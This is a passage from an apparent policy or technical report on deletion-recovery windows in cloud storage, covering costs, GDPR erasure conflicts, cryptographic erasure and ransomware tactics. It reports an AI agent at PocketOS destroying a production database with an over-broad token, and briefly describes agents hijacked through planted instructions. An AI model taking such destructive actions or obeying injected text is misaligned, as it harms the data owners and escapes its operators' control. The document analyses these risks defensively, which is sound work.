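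Snowflake suggests turning off the detailed history for such a table and copying it once a day into a protected one. This cuts the total from 32.2 TB to 2 TB, but daily copies alone would not satisfy a reversibility requirement. Most tables don't have this problem. The largest tables in a data warehouse usually record events such as sales, and Snowflake's customers add rows to them far more often than they change old ones. The tables that change often tend to be small.

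The platform itself causes some turnover. When a customer loads data in many small pieces, Snowflake merges them in the background, keeps the deleted originals as history and charges for storing them. The merge loses no data, because the new block holds the same rows. A reversibility requirement should exempt such merges if the platform can still rebuild earlier states without the old blocks.

The cost of point-in-time recovery depends on the size of the database, because the platform must store a full copy as well as a log of changes. For a 500 GB database that writes 20 GB of log a day, one full copy costs $11.50 a month at $0.023 per GB-month, and a week of log costs $3.22. Copy-on-write snapshots avoid the cost of the full copy only if the platform doesn't keep a separate copy as well.

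### How long the window should be

A longer window rescues more mistakes, but each extra day rescues fewer than the one before. Suppose a customer suffers *r* mistaken deletions a year, each of which costs *L* unless somebody restores the data. Let *F*(*w*) be the chance that somebody notices a mistake within *w* days, and *c* the yearly cost of making the window one day longer. A window of *w* days then saves *r* × *L* × *F*(*w*) a year and costs *c* × *w*. The customer should extend it until one more day costs as much as it saves:

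*r* × *L* × *F*′(*w*) = *c*,

where *F*′(*w*) is the extra chance of noticing that the next day brings.

The answer depends on how quickly people notice. The simplest assumption is that a mistake nobody has noticed yet is equally likely to come to light on any given day, however old it is. If noticing takes *T* days on average, then *F*(*w*) = 1 − e<sup>−*w*/*T*</sup>, and the best window is

*w* = *T* × ln(*rL*/(*cT*)).

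These inputs are illustrative. A firm makes one serious mistake every ten years (*r* = 0.1), which would cost it $200,000, and notices after two days on average. It deletes 100 GB a day and pays $0.023 per GB-month for storage. Each extra day in the window means storing another 100 GB all year, so *c* is $27.60, and the best window is about 12 days. If the firm takes ten days on average to notice, the best window is about 43 days.

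The table shows the expected yearly cost for several windows, adding the losses that nobody notices in time to the cost of storage.

| Window | Noticed in time, *T* = 2 days | Yearly cost, *T* = 2 days | Noticed in time, *T* = 10 days | Yearly cost, *T* = 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 63% | $7,413 | 18% | $16,430 |
| 7 days | 97% | $797 | 50% | $10,125 |
| 12 days | 99.8% | $381 | 70% | $6,355 |
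| 30 days | Nearly 100% | $828 | 95% | $1,824 |
| 43 days | Nearly 100% | $1,187 | 99% | $1,458 |

With these inputs, a window that is too short costs much more than one that is too long. If the firm chooses 12 days but takes 10 days on average to notice a mistake, it can expect to lose about $4,900 a year more than necessary. If it chooses 43 days but takes only 2 on average, it wastes about $800. A firm that doesn't know which average applies could choose 30 days and stay within $450 of the best result in either case.

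The best window depends only logarithmically on the price of storage. If the price doubled, the best window for a firm that notices a destructive action after two days would shrink by only 1.4 days. Such an increase is plausible, since demand from AI data centres has already doubled the price of both solid-state and hard drives (Shanklin, 2026, *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*). The French cloud host OVHcloud announced increases of up to 87% in August (Sayer, 2026, *Grand prix*), and the storage maker NetApp raised its prices for hard-drive systems by up to 40% at the end of October (Kovar, 2026, *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent*).

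Customers may pay for only part of the rise in drive prices. Kannisto writes that large hard drives more than tripled in price within a year, yet Storadera raised its charge by about 14%. Google's list price is still roughly $0.02, the figure Noer and Roth used in 2024.

For some data, *cT* is at least as large as *rL*, so no window is worth its cost. If the firm in the example notices a mistaken deletion after two days, it would have to delete about 36,000 GB a day to reach that point. A service that handles huge volumes of disposable data could reach it much more easily, because losing that data costs little.

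The model leaves out several things that would change the answer. It assumes that data can be restored as soon as anyone notices the loss, but at PocketOS that took days, so a real window needs extra time. *L* should include only the loss that a restore prevents, so a customer with good backups has less to gain from a window. A small firm that could not survive a $200,000 loss should pay for more protection than the average suggests. Being able to undo deletions may also make people less careful. Noer and Roth describe a related effect as a benefit, that firms can clear out old data faster when they know they can undo mistakes. Longer windows also keep personal data for longer and give attackers more opportunity to inflate a victim's storage bill.

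### How quickly people notice

Google's engineers say that people notice or report most account hijackings and data problems within 60 days. They conclude there may be little reason to keep soft-deleted data longer, and list 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common retention periods.

That figure is compatible with very different windows. If "most" means just over half, the exponential model gives an average noticing time of about 87 days, and the firm in the example should keep deleted data for about six months. If "most" means 95%, the average is 20 days and the best window is about 72 days. Google's figure also includes hijacked accounts, whose owners may not log in for weeks, so it probably overstates how long a business takes to notice that its production database is gone.

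The time it takes to notice a mistake also varies too much for one average to describe it well. Google's engineers expect people to notice quickly when a whole database suddenly empties, but word of a gradual loss may take days to reach the right person, and the hardest cases they reviewed took weeks or months to notice. Suppose that nine mistakes in ten take two days on average to notice, and the tenth takes 30. The best window in the example then rises from 12 days to about 26, and most of that increase is needed for the one slow mistake in ten.

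A company can also notice data loss sooner instead of lengthening the window. Gmail runs automated checks that find inconsistencies in its data within 24 hours. These checks use a significant share of Gmail's computing power, and the largest takes so much that Google splits it into 10 to 14 parts and runs one a day. But such checks would not flag an unwanted deletion that left the data consistent.

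Google's figures predate today's agents, so they describe people and conventional software. The evidence on agents consists of individual cases. Crane discovered the PocketOS deletion within minutes, while the Railway customer gcerdas16 asked for help only after the 48 hours had passed. These cases can't provide an average, partly because people who never notice a loss can't report it.

Security firms publish statistics on how long intruders remain undetected, but these would be a poor guide to how long an agent's mistaken deletion goes unnoticed, because intruders try to hide, whereas an agent usually leaves the command in its log. A user who watches the agent work may see the mistake immediately. If the agent works overnight on files that nobody opens until the end of the quarter, a 30-day recovery window may be too short.

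### Exempting temporary data

Platforms already let customers exclude data that isn't worth keeping. Google Cloud recommends putting temporary objects in buckets without soft deletion. Its examples include query results, staging files, the pieces a program assembles into a larger object, and anything a customer could lose without affecting production. It also advises customers to rename objects with its move command, because if a program copies an object and then deletes the original, the customer still pays to store the deleted original.

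Noer and Roth suggest that customers choose a cost threshold, such as a 20% increase, and turn soft deletion off for every bucket above it. A Google tool lists a project's 100 most expensive buckets for this purpose. They advise customers to first consider how important the data is and whether other copies exist, but a script that applies only the threshold checks neither. A small bucket of frequently updated customer records could exceed the threshold as easily as a bucket of scratch files. Customers can also turn off soft deletion across a whole organisation, as Google Cloud's *Disable soft delete* explains.

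Snowflake ties the exemption to the type of table. Tables are permanent by default, and permanent tables get the seven days of Fail-safe even if the customer sets Time Travel to zero. A customer who wants less protection has to create a "transient" or "temporary" table, which has at most one day of history and no Fail-safe. To make an existing permanent table transient, the customer has to copy its contents into a new table and drop the old one, which Snowflake still keeps for the usual period.

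This is a better model for a requirement than a switch that turns off protection for existing data. An agent that misjudges what is temporary could still put the only copy of something valuable in an unprotected table, but it couldn't remove protection from data already stored. The exemption would also avoid most of the cost, because most of it comes from short-lived data.

### Who pays, and what agents change

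At present, customers usually pay for the storage that reversible deletion requires. When Google introduced soft deletion in March 2024, it turned the feature on for existing buckets. Until the end of August, it waived the charge for the first seven days of storage. It then began billing at normal prices, so customers who did nothing started paying for a feature they had not requested. Instaclustr avoided this expense by turning the feature off. Snowflake describes its protection as free of additional charge, and the feature itself is, but customers pay for the storage it uses.

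Making customers pay to store deleted data gives careful customers a reason to cut waste, but it also encourages others to drop the protection to save a few dollars. Providers have a mixed incentive too, since a mandatory window would increase the storage they sell. If platforms had to pay instead, they would have more reason to compress deleted data or move it to cheaper drives. They would probably also raise prices for everyone, so customers who delete little would subsidise those who delete a lot. Charging by deleted volume and exempting temporary data seems fairer, as long as the charge doesn't exceed the normal storage price.

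Agents complicate this because the account's owner pays for whatever they leave behind. According to AWS's *Billing and usage reporting for Amazon S3*, AWS bills a bucket's owner unless the owner has set it to charge its users. An owner may not know what an automated tool is doing. In *Storage bucket class A and B operations file versioning*, a Google customer with a mostly archival bucket asked about unexpected charges after finding many soft-deleted objects. The customer suspected but had not confirmed that a synchronisation program was creating and deleting temporary files.

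Agents probably raise turnover, although the evidence comes from working practices such as FN2's disposable databases, not from measurements of deleted data. If 50 agents each created and discarded two full copies of a 10 GB database every day, they would delete 1,000 GB a day. At $0.023 per GB-month, a seven-day window would cost $161 a month and a 30-day window would cost $690. If the agents used copy-on-write branches instead and changed 1% of the data in each, those costs would fall to $1.61 and $6.90.

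File edits could use up storage faster on platforms that keep a full copy of every version. An agent that saved a 200 MB file 500 times a day would produce 100 GB of old versions a day, as much as the whole firm in the earlier example deletes. A platform could reduce this by storing only the differences between versions, or by keeping every version for a day and then one per hour. The second method would save more space, but after the first day the platform could no longer restore the exact state before each change.

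If agents delete more data without making more mistakes, the best window becomes slightly shorter. If they double both the amount of deleted data and the number of costly mistakes, the two effects cancel out in the formula, so the best window stays the same length but the customer pays twice as much for it.

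## Erasure law: when recoverable data is data that should be gone

The deleted data that a platform holds during a reversal window is often about people. Some of them will have asked the company to erase it, and in Europe they often have a legal right to have it erased. The window keeps their data recoverable for days or weeks after the company has agreed to remove it.

The main law is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A platform that only stores it on the controller's behalf is a processor. If a shop keeps its customer records with a database host, the shop is the controller and must answer a customer's erasure request, but the host's reversal window determines when the record is gone.

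### Two duties in one regulation

Article 5 of the GDPR lets organisations keep data that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary". Article 17 gives the controller "the obligation to erase personal data without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies, such as the person withdrawing consent or the controller no longer needing the data. Two of the five exceptions are relevant here, and they let a controller keep data that EU or national law requires it to keep and data it needs for a legal claim.

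The same regulation treats the loss of data as a failure. Article 32, *Security of processing*, requires security that fits the risk, including the means to restore "access to personal data in a timely manner" after a physical or technical incident. Controllers must test their security measures regularly. Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration" of personal data, or to somebody seeing it without permission.

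An agent that mistakenly deletes a customer database can cause a data breach even if no outsider sees the data. Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, says in its breach guide that a controller must document every breach but need not report all of them. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the controller has 72 hours to notify the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Restoring the data within an hour makes that risk much smaller, so a reversal window helps a controller comply with the GDPR's breach rules.

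The two duties seldom apply to the same record. If an agent deletes a record by mistake, the controller usually still has a lawful reason to hold it and should get it back, but a record should go if a customer has validly asked for its erasure. The conflict arises because the platform receives the same ordinary delete command in both cases, and the command doesn't include the reason for the deletion. A platform that treats every deletion as a possible mistake keeps data that people had a right to have erased, while one that treats every deletion as an erasure request cannot undo what agents do.

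### What European authorities found in 2025

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's national data protection authorities. For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure, and 764 controllers answered their questions. Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers had no procedure for removing a person's data from backups and waited until the copies expired or newer ones overwrote them. Many also excluded backups from erasure requests by default, without giving a reason. One authority found controllers that deleted data in stages over such long periods that it struggled to judge whether they were acting "without undue delay".

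The EDPB does not say how long that is for backups. It lists guidance on this as something it and the authorities may consider, so there is no European answer yet on whether 7 days or 37 would be acceptable. It accepts that changing backups "might not always be advisable", because organisations need intact copies if ransomware locks their data. A controller that leaves its backups unchanged should keep track of erasure requests and carry them out again, as far as possible, on any system it restores.

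One controller uses a solution much like soft deletion, which the EDPB calls interesting. When a retention period ends, a tool gathers everything the organisation holds about a person and moves it to a separate system that employees cannot access. The data is permanently deleted a month later. The report's best practices include a similar arrangement.

This only weakly supports reversal windows. The tool acts at the end of a planned retention period, but a person can request erasure at any time. The report also describes the separate system as anonymised, and if its contents cannot identify anyone, nobody could restore a person's record from them. The recommendations are not binding either.

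The report is more critical of controllers that only appear to delete data. Some let people close an account or remove a profile and considered the request settled, although the data stayed in their internal systems. In the EDPB's view, confusing these steps with deletion undermines the right to erasure. An application that hides a row by setting a deleted_at time but never purges it has the same defect.

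The survey can't show how common these problems are, because the authorities recruited controllers in different ways, and only some made answering compulsory. The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers and received 764 answers, 431 of them from the public sector. About 70% of the controllers that answered received fewer than ten erasure requests a year, which is probably a poor guide to how many a large online shop receives.

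The fines on record concern much longer delays than a reversal window would cause. The legal maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EDPB's examples are a €75,000 fine for a Finnish parking enforcement company, which a court reduced to €70,000, and a €6,000 Dutch fine for ignoring removal requests. *Arp-Hansen Hotels Should Get Data Fine, Danish Agency Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2020) reports that Denmark's Datatilsynet proposed fining the hotel group 1.1 million kroner over about 500,000 guest profiles that the group had no legitimate reason to keep, although the authority knew of no improper use of them. According to the legal news site JD Supra, Danske Bank faced a proposed fine of about $1.5 million after reporting itself, and blamed the difficulty of deleting data from its interlocked systems.

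None of these cases was decided on the basis of a few days' delay meant to catch mistakes. But the Danske Bank case suggests that having systems that make deletion difficult is a weak defence, and a platform that builds in a reversal window creates that difficulty deliberately.

### How the delays add up

A soft-deleted record stays in the database until the recovery window ends, so every backup taken during that window contains it. The time the record remains recoverable is therefore the window plus the life of the last backup that contains it. If a shop deletes a record on the day it receives an erasure request, its host purges deleted records after 7 days, and the shop keeps each daily backup for 30 days, the record can remain in a backup for about 37 days after the request.

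| Day | What happens | Where the record still exists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The shop deletes the record | In the database, soft-deleted, and in the last 30 days of backups |
| 7 | The host purges the record, just after that day's backup | In backups made up to day 7 |
| 30 | The last backup that holds the record as live expires | In the backups from days 1 to 7, marked as deleted |
| 37 | The backup from day 7 expires | Nowhere |

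Without the window, the last copy would have expired on day 30. More generally, if copy *i* dates from time *t*<sub>i</sub> and the platform or customer keeps it for a period *B*<sub>i</sub>, the last copy disappears at

*E* = max(*t*<sub>i</sub> + *B*<sub>i</sub>), taken over every copy made before the purge.

If a platform keeps daily backups for *B* days and has a window of *W* days, this comes to *W* + *B* days, or 37 days in the example.

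Less frequent backups make the effect uneven. ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups* (2025), by a Polish data protection consultancy, describes a company that keeps daily copies for 10 days and monthly copies for a year. Suppose it makes the monthly copy on the first of the month and deletes a record on 28 January. If the deletion is immediate, the last monthly copy with the record dates from 1 January and expires 338 days after the deletion. With a seven-day window, the record is still there on 1 February, so that day's copy includes it and expires 369 days after 28 January. Had the company deleted the record on 10 January, the window would have made no difference to the monthly copies. The average delay over all possible dates is still seven days, but only about a quarter of the records are delayed, each by a month.

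Point-in-time recovery lengthens the delay further. To return a database to any moment in the past week, the platform needs a full copy older than that moment. If it makes full copies weekly, including one just before the purge on day 7, it has to keep that copy until day 21, when the next copy, from day 14, is a week old. The delay is therefore the sum of the window, the gap between full copies, and the period the customer can return to.

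Copies made for agents can outlast all of these. If an agent opens a branch of the production database on day 3, the branch includes the soft-deleted record. If the branch stays open for 60 days, the record survives until day 63. The branch takes up almost no extra space and may not appear on any list of backups. A company that saves a checkpoint after every change its agent makes has many such copies to account for.

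These periods compare with a one-month deadline for answering erasure requests. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tells controllers to answer a request without undue delay, within a month at most, and to tell the person whether they have erased the data. Controllers can take two further months if the request is complex. Because months differ in length, the ICO suggests that organisations that want a fixed deadline use 28 days.

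A seven-day window fits within that limit if the controller finds and deletes the record within about three weeks of the request. A 30-day window, which looked like a sensible compromise on cost for a firm that doesn't know how fast it notices mistakes, uses up the whole month. If only the purge counts as erasure, the controller would have to delete the record on the day the request arrived and might still be late. Erasing backups will usually take longer than a month with either window, which is why the missing definition of "undue delay" matters so much for backups.

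A company can start planned deletions early. If it has promised to remove job applications after 180 days, it can delete them on day 173 so that the seven-day window ends on time, or on day 143 so that the last backup has also expired by then. It can't start early on a deletion request that arrives without warning.

### When hidden data counts as deleted

In the UK, a controller that has to erase someone's data must also take steps to erase it from backups, according to the ICO's guidance as it stood in October 2025. It need not overwrite the backups immediately if it puts the data "beyond use", which means doing nothing with the data except holding it until a newer backup replaces it on an established schedule. The controller must also be "absolutely clear" with the person about what will happen to the backup copies. The ICO considers that holding data this way may be unlikely to pose a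 significant risk, depending on the context.

A reversal window probably does not meet this test. The guidance concerns backups that the controller cannot overwrite immediately, but a platform that soft-deletes a record could purge it at once. The record also stays available for one use, since anyone with the right permission can restore it. A platform could get closer to the test by letting customers lock records that somebody has asked them to erase, so that nobody can restore them through the interface or the API. But the window would then no longer protect those records against mistakes.

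In Danish practice, whether data counts as deleted depends on how easily somebody could get it back. *Sletning af persondata*, by the Danish law firm Njord Law, explains that removing data from the user interface while keeping it in the underlying system is not sufficient deletion, because somebody could reasonably recreate the data. The firm adds that data can count as deleted if the reference to it is gone and it remains on a disk only until something overwrites it, a view it attributes to Datatilsynet. Deletion also has to be more thorough the more somebody would gain from recovering the data, or the more the data could hurt the person it describes.

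On this view, soft-deleted data does not count as deleted, because the customer can restore it quickly and completely, which is the purpose of a reversal window. The leftover internal data that Railway's staff had to retrieve for PocketOS comes closer to the Danish idea of deleted data, but it was also much less useful to the customer.

Datatilsynet has had guidance on deletion, including from backups, since January 2019 (*Årsberetning 2019*). According to Njord Law, a controller must delete one person's data from a backup if it can do so without risking damage to the rest. If it cannot, it should note what it would have deleted and delete it after any restore. The firm had advised clients to do this for years because it considered repeatedly opening and editing a backup riskier than leaving a few records in it, and it welcomed the authority's confirmation.

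France's approach is similar but somewhat more relaxed, according to ODO 24. The controller erases the data from its live systems, tells the person when the backups will expire and makes sure a restore doesn't bring the data back.

Poland's data protection office (UODO) is stricter. *Usuwanie danych z kopii zapasowych systemów informatycznych* (2025), an article in its November bulletin, states that a controller must also remove the data from backups and should therefore choose backup systems that allow it. ODO 24 reads the article as requiring controllers to restore each backup by hand, delete the person's data and rebuild the backup, which it considers practically impossible. It also sees an insoluble conflict with the preferred cybersecurity practice of keeping copies that nobody can alter for a fixed period.

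Unalterable backups do conflict with erasure law because they delay erasure, but a company can shorten the delay, without editing any backup, by keeping them for 30 days instead of a year. The Polish position may also be less settled than the article suggests. UODO (2025) warns that not every article in the bulletin states the authority's official view, and Poland's digital ministry has advised financial technology firms that they may delete a person's data along with the whole backup once it is no longer useful.

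California comes closest to a clear rule. Its privacy statute makes no allowance for backups, but regulations from the state's attorney general let businesses delay erasing data from them, as JD Supra explains. A business may wait until it restores the backup to an active system, or next accesses or uses it for a sale, disclosure or other commercial purpose. Because the rule sets no fixed deadline, a backup that nobody touches could hold the data for years. The rule does not clearly cover soft-deleted records in a live database.

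Most authorities tolerate a delay in erasing data from backups that are hard to edit and that the controller leaves alone. They are much less likely to tolerate a delay in a live system, where the platform could delete the record in a second. A reversibility requirement would cause the second kind of delay, because data kept so that a deletion can be reversed stays in the live system.

### A separate path for erasure requests

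The simplest remedy is to let controllers skip the window for records that somebody has asked them to erase. Ordinary deletions would stay reversible, while a second command, used only for erasure requests, would purge immediately. With the 30-day backups from the example, the live record would be gone on day 0 and the last copy would expire on day 30 instead of day 37.

An erasure command is irreversible, and an agent might call it. The effective window, as defined earlier, depends on the fastest route to a purge, so an erasure command without a delay reduces the window to zero for every credential that can use it. Atlassian's script had a permanent-delete mode for this kind of legal duty, and staff ran the script in that mode on 883 live sites.

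An agent can erase the wrong data even when it uses its tools carefully. The shop's agent, for example, confused two customers with similar names. If one of them had asked for erasure, the agent would have purged the other's record while trying to comply with Article 17. Losing that record would have been a breach, and the shop would still have held the data it should have erased.

Several limits would make the path safer without making it useless:

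- The command accepts one person's records at a time and cannot remove a table, a volume or a project.
- It needs a permission that the platform leaves out of ordinary tokens, including the tokens that agents use.
- An agent may prepare an erasure, but a person has to release it.
- The platform caps the number of erasures per day and lets customers raise the cap in advance.

Going by the survey figures, these limits would probably be a small burden for most organisations. A controller that gets fewer than ten requests a year can easily have someone check each one, and would never exceed a cap of ten a day. If an agent ran the command in a loop over 10,000 customers, the cap would stop it after ten. A large consumer service would need a higher cap, which would give it less protection. According to the EDPB, many controllers already process requests entirely by hand, which lets a person oversee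 each one but takes more effort.

A short delay before the purge may also be lawful if the controller uses the time to check the request. The controller has to confirm who is asking, find the right records and see whether an exception applies. The EDPB suggests restricting the data under Article 18 during these checks, which means storing it but otherwise largely not using it. A shop could restrict the record on the day of the request, have a second employee compare the names by day 3 and purge the record that day. During those three days, the data would be as safe from a hasty agent as in a reversal window. The same three days would be harder to defend as "without undue delay" if the shop only waited for a timer to run out and nobody checked the record.

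### Replaying erasures after a restore

Restoring a backup creates a second problem. If the shop erases a customer's record on day 0 and then restores a backup from the day before to repair an agent's mistake, the record comes back. Article 32 requires the shop to restore data, but doing so here undoes the erasure that Article 17 required.

Datatilsynet expects controllers to have considered how to stop deleted information from returning with a backup. Its inspection questionnaire, *Spørgeskema om procedurer for sletning i forbindelse med behandling af personoplysninger*, asks how an organisation prevents this and how it protects the integrity of any deletion logs it has to run again.

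The usual method is to keep a list of erasures. Each entry holds the time of the erasure and the record's identifier, but not the person's name or other details, which is how ODO 24 describes the Danish recommendation. After restoring the database to time *t*, staff repeat every erasure dated after *t* before letting users back in. The list must be stored outside the database, or the restore would roll it back too. Staff must keep each entry for as long as any backup could contain the record, so the company with yearly copies needs to keep entries for a year.

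The method depends on identifiers that don't change. When Atlassian first rebuilt its customers' sites, it gave them new identifiers, so a list of the old ones would have matched nothing. The list also has to cover every place the company might restore from, including snapshots and agents' branches.

It also gives agents another way to do lasting damage. Suppose an agent wrongly erases 500 customers and the company restores them from a backup. If their identifiers are on the list, the replay deletes them again, much as a clean-up routine on Railway kept deleting a project that its owner had already recovered. Staff need to be able to review the list before running it and remove entries that no customer asked for. Linking every entry to the customer's original request would make this quick, because the 500 mistaken entries would have no request to link to.

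A replay list keeps erased data from returning to use, which is what the UK and Danish positions mainly require of backups. It doesn't remove any data sooner, so it would not be enough under the stricter reading of the Polish article.

### Cryptographic erasure

Cryptographic erasure aims to reach the backups themselves. It makes data unreadable in every copy by destroying the key that encrypts it. An application could use it for erasure requests like this:

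1. When a customer signs up, create a key for that customer alone.
2. Encrypt the customer's personal details with the key before storing them.
3. Keep the keys in a separate store, with separate backups.
4. On a valid erasure request, destroy that customer's key.

The details remain in the database and in each backup, but nobody can read them any more. The controller doesn't have to open any of the backups, and copies that nobody can alter pose no problem.

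The legal effect of destroying the key depends on whether any copy of it survives. The University of Southern Denmark tells its staff that encrypted information is still personal data as long as someone can make it readable and identify the people in it. By that reasoning, it stops being personal data once no one can do this, but a forgotten copy of the key would mean someone still can. Search indexes, logs and exported spreadsheets often hold the same details unencrypted, and destroying the key doesn't erase those. The encryption also has to stay unbroken for as long as the encrypted copies exist.

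Keys also need protection from accidental deletion, which again leaves erased data recoverable for a time. AWS waits at least seven days before deleting an encryption key, so a customer who used a separate AWS key for each person could not complete an erasure any faster. A company that stores the keys in its own small database needs backups of that database, and until the last backup containing a deleted key expires, someone could restore the key and read the data.

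Suppose the company keeps its main backups for a year and its key backups for seven days, and destroys a customer's key on day 0. Her data becomes permanently unreadable on day 7, when the last key backup expires, instead of nearly a year later. But if an agent empties the key database and nobody notices for ten days, all the personal data in a year's worth of backups becomes permanently unreadable too. The company can recover lost keys only for as long as it keeps backups of them, however long it keeps backups of the data.

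The long backups still protect against everything else. If an agent drops the orders table but leaves the keys alone, the company can recover the orders for up to a year. Cryptographic erasure therefore concentrates the danger in one small database, which the company can guard far more closely than all its data. No agent's ordinary token should give access to that database.

The table compares the approaches for a host with a seven-day window and a shop with 30-day backups. In the last row, the shop keeps key backups for seven days.

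| How the shop erases a record | Live record unreadable or gone | Last readable backup gone | If an agent picks the wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft deletion | Day 7 | Day 37 | The shop can undo it for 7 days |
| Separate path that skips the window | Day 0 | Day 30 | The shop needs a backup and must strike the entry from its replay list |
| Cryptographic erasure | Day 0 | Day 7 | The shop must restore the key within 7 days |

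For a single erasure request, the separate path with a replay list is probably the best fit for most organisations. It needs no new encryption, and a record erased by mistake can still be recovered from backups for a month. But a small firm that relies entirely on its host's reversal window has no backups, so it has the most to lose from an erasure command that takes effect immediately.

### When law or a court requires retention

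A reversibility requirement would be a legal duty to keep data, but the exception for legal obligations in Article 17 of the GDPR covers only duties under EU or member state law. If an EU statute required a seven-day reversal window, a controller could probably rely on it to wait seven days before erasing. Neither a US state's law nor a platform's terms of service could justify that delay for data covered by the GDPR.

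Article 28 applies the same distinction to processors. At the end of a contract, a platform must delete or return the personal data, as the controller chooses, unless EU or national law requires it to store the data. During the contract, it must follow the controller's documented instructions. A host that is told to erase data immediately but keeps it recoverable for a compulsory week could therefore put its customer in breach and break its own obligations. The EU Data Act already requires cloud providers to keep data retrievable for a time when a customer leaves, so a statutory holding period would not be new, but a platform can't create one itself.

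Article 32 of Spain's 2018 data protection act requires controllers to block data when they erase it. They must set the data aside and prevent anyone from using or even viewing it, except to hand it to courts, prosecutors or competent authorities investigating possible liability. Once the time limit for such claims has passed, they must destroy the data. The delay can last years, far longer than any reversal window in use. But the purpose of blocking is to preserve evidence, and controllers cannot use the blocked data as a spare copy.

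A statute on reversibility could borrow the restriction by letting a platform use held data only to reverse a mistaken deletion, and barring it from analysing the data, training models on it or showing it to staff. This would bring data held during the recovery window closer to the UK's idea of data "beyond use". It would also address a criticism in the EDPB's report, which found controllers applying their longest mandatory retention period to data it was not meant to cover.

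Courts can also extend a holding period that a company meant to be short. OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing it for copyright infringement, argued that these conversations might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even if users had asked for their deletion or privacy laws might require it. OpenAI objected, but district judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

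On 9 October Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended the order. As of 26 September, OpenAI no longer had to preserve new logs, except those from certain accounts the publishers had singled out. It returned to its usual deletion schedule for new conversations but still had to keep the logs it had already saved for the case. When the order ended, someone who had deleted a conversation in June 2025 and expected it to be gone in July could not know how much longer it would exist.

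A US court order is not an obligation under EU or member state law, so for users in Europe, a controller in OpenAI's position would have to rely on another exception, most plausibly the one for legal claims. That exception fits a conversation that may contain evidence much better than it fits the private conversations of millions of people who have nothing to do with the dispute.

The length of a reversal window affects how far back such an order can reach. Any deleted data a platform still holds when the order arrives is available to the court, and equally to a thief. With a 30-day window, an order on 13 May could catch conversations that users had deleted since mid-April. With a seven-day window, it would have reached back only to 6 May. After the order, the length of the window made no difference, because OpenAI had to keep everything for the next four and a half months.

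The order did not cover business customers whose contracts provided for zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their requests and responses. OpenAI therefore had no copies that a court could order it to keep, or that it could restore if a customer's own agent deleted a result the customer needed.

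## How attackers can defeat or exploit a reversal window

Criminals, like courts, may have an interest in deleted data. They may want to destroy it permanently so that its owner pays a ransom, or they may want to read it. A reversal window makes it harder for them to destroy the data but can make it easier for them to read it.

A reversal window works against mistakes because whoever makes one usually stops there. The agent at PocketOS had an over-broad token, but it sent one deletion request and didn't look for backups to delete, as an intruder does. A hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads, such as a web page or an add-on. It can be as persistent as the attacker wants, but only within the permissions its owner gave it.

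### Intruders who can remove the protection

Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes an attack on a large company by a criminal group it calls Storm-0501. The intruders took over an administrator account that belonged to a program and had no second login step. They made themselves owners of everything the company kept in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. After copying the data out, they deleted storage accounts in bulk, along with disk snapshots, restore points and groups of backups.

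Some deletions failed because the company had set resource locks, which guard against accidental deletion, and immutability policies, which stop anyone from changing or deleting stored files for a set time. As owners, the intruders could remove many of these protections, and they went on deleting. Where an immutability policy still blocked deletion, they encrypted the files with a new key and then deleted the key. The company could still recover the key through Azure Key Vault's soft deletion, as long as nobody purged it early.

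Only data with protection that an administrator could not remove survived the deletions. An administrator has more ways to purge data than an agent with ordinary rights, so the effective reversal window can be shorter when an administrator deletes the data.

Intruders who can't shorten a window may be able to wait it out. According to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, an attacker who soft-deletes every backup succeeds if the owner notices only after the soft-deletion period has ended. The earlier estimate of the best window treated the time until somebody notices as random, but an intruder can lengthen it by starting just before a holiday or by switching off alerts. If an office closes for ten days, a seven-day window that starts on the first evening ends before anyone is back.

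### Overwriting files with the attacker's key

An attacker needs far fewer rights on a platform that lets customers overwrite data without keeping the old copy. *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025), by the security company Halcyon, describes a campaign against S3, AWS's object storage. An attacker nicknamed Codefinger obtained customers' credentials and used them to overwrite the customers' files with encrypted copies that only the attacker had the key to.

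S3 offered this kind of encryption for customers who want to hold their own keys. AWS uses the key to carry out the request, then discards it and logs only a code from which nobody can reconstruct the key. The attacker also set a rule to delete the files within seven days, as a deadline for the ransom. Halcyon had found two victims and knew of no way to recover the files without the key.

The damage came from overwriting, so a delay on deletions would not have helped. Versioning would have helped if it had already been on and the stolen credentials could not be used to delete old versions. Customers save money by setting clean-up rules that delete old versions, and an attacker could use the same rules. A platform that protects versions from direct deletion therefore also has to protect them from a sudden change in those rules.

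AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* confirms that the attackers used valid credentials and exploited no flaw. AWS finds it difficult to distinguish such malicious use from a customer's own. Its automatic countermeasures stopped what it calls a high percentage of attempts, though it gives no figure. It advises customers to turn on versioning, keep copies in another account and, above all, avoid long-lived access keys.

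AWS later announced, in *Amazon S3 to disable the use of SSE-C encryption by default* (November 2025), that new buckets would block customer-held keys unless their owners enabled them. AWS said it wanted to simplify the choice of encryption and did not mention the attacks. The change began on 6 April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026), and now applies in every region except Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Accounts that already held files encrypted this way kept their old settings. Where the new default applies, an attacker whose credential can only read and write files can no longer carry out this attack, because turning the feature on requires a separate permission.

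### What a surviving copy is worth

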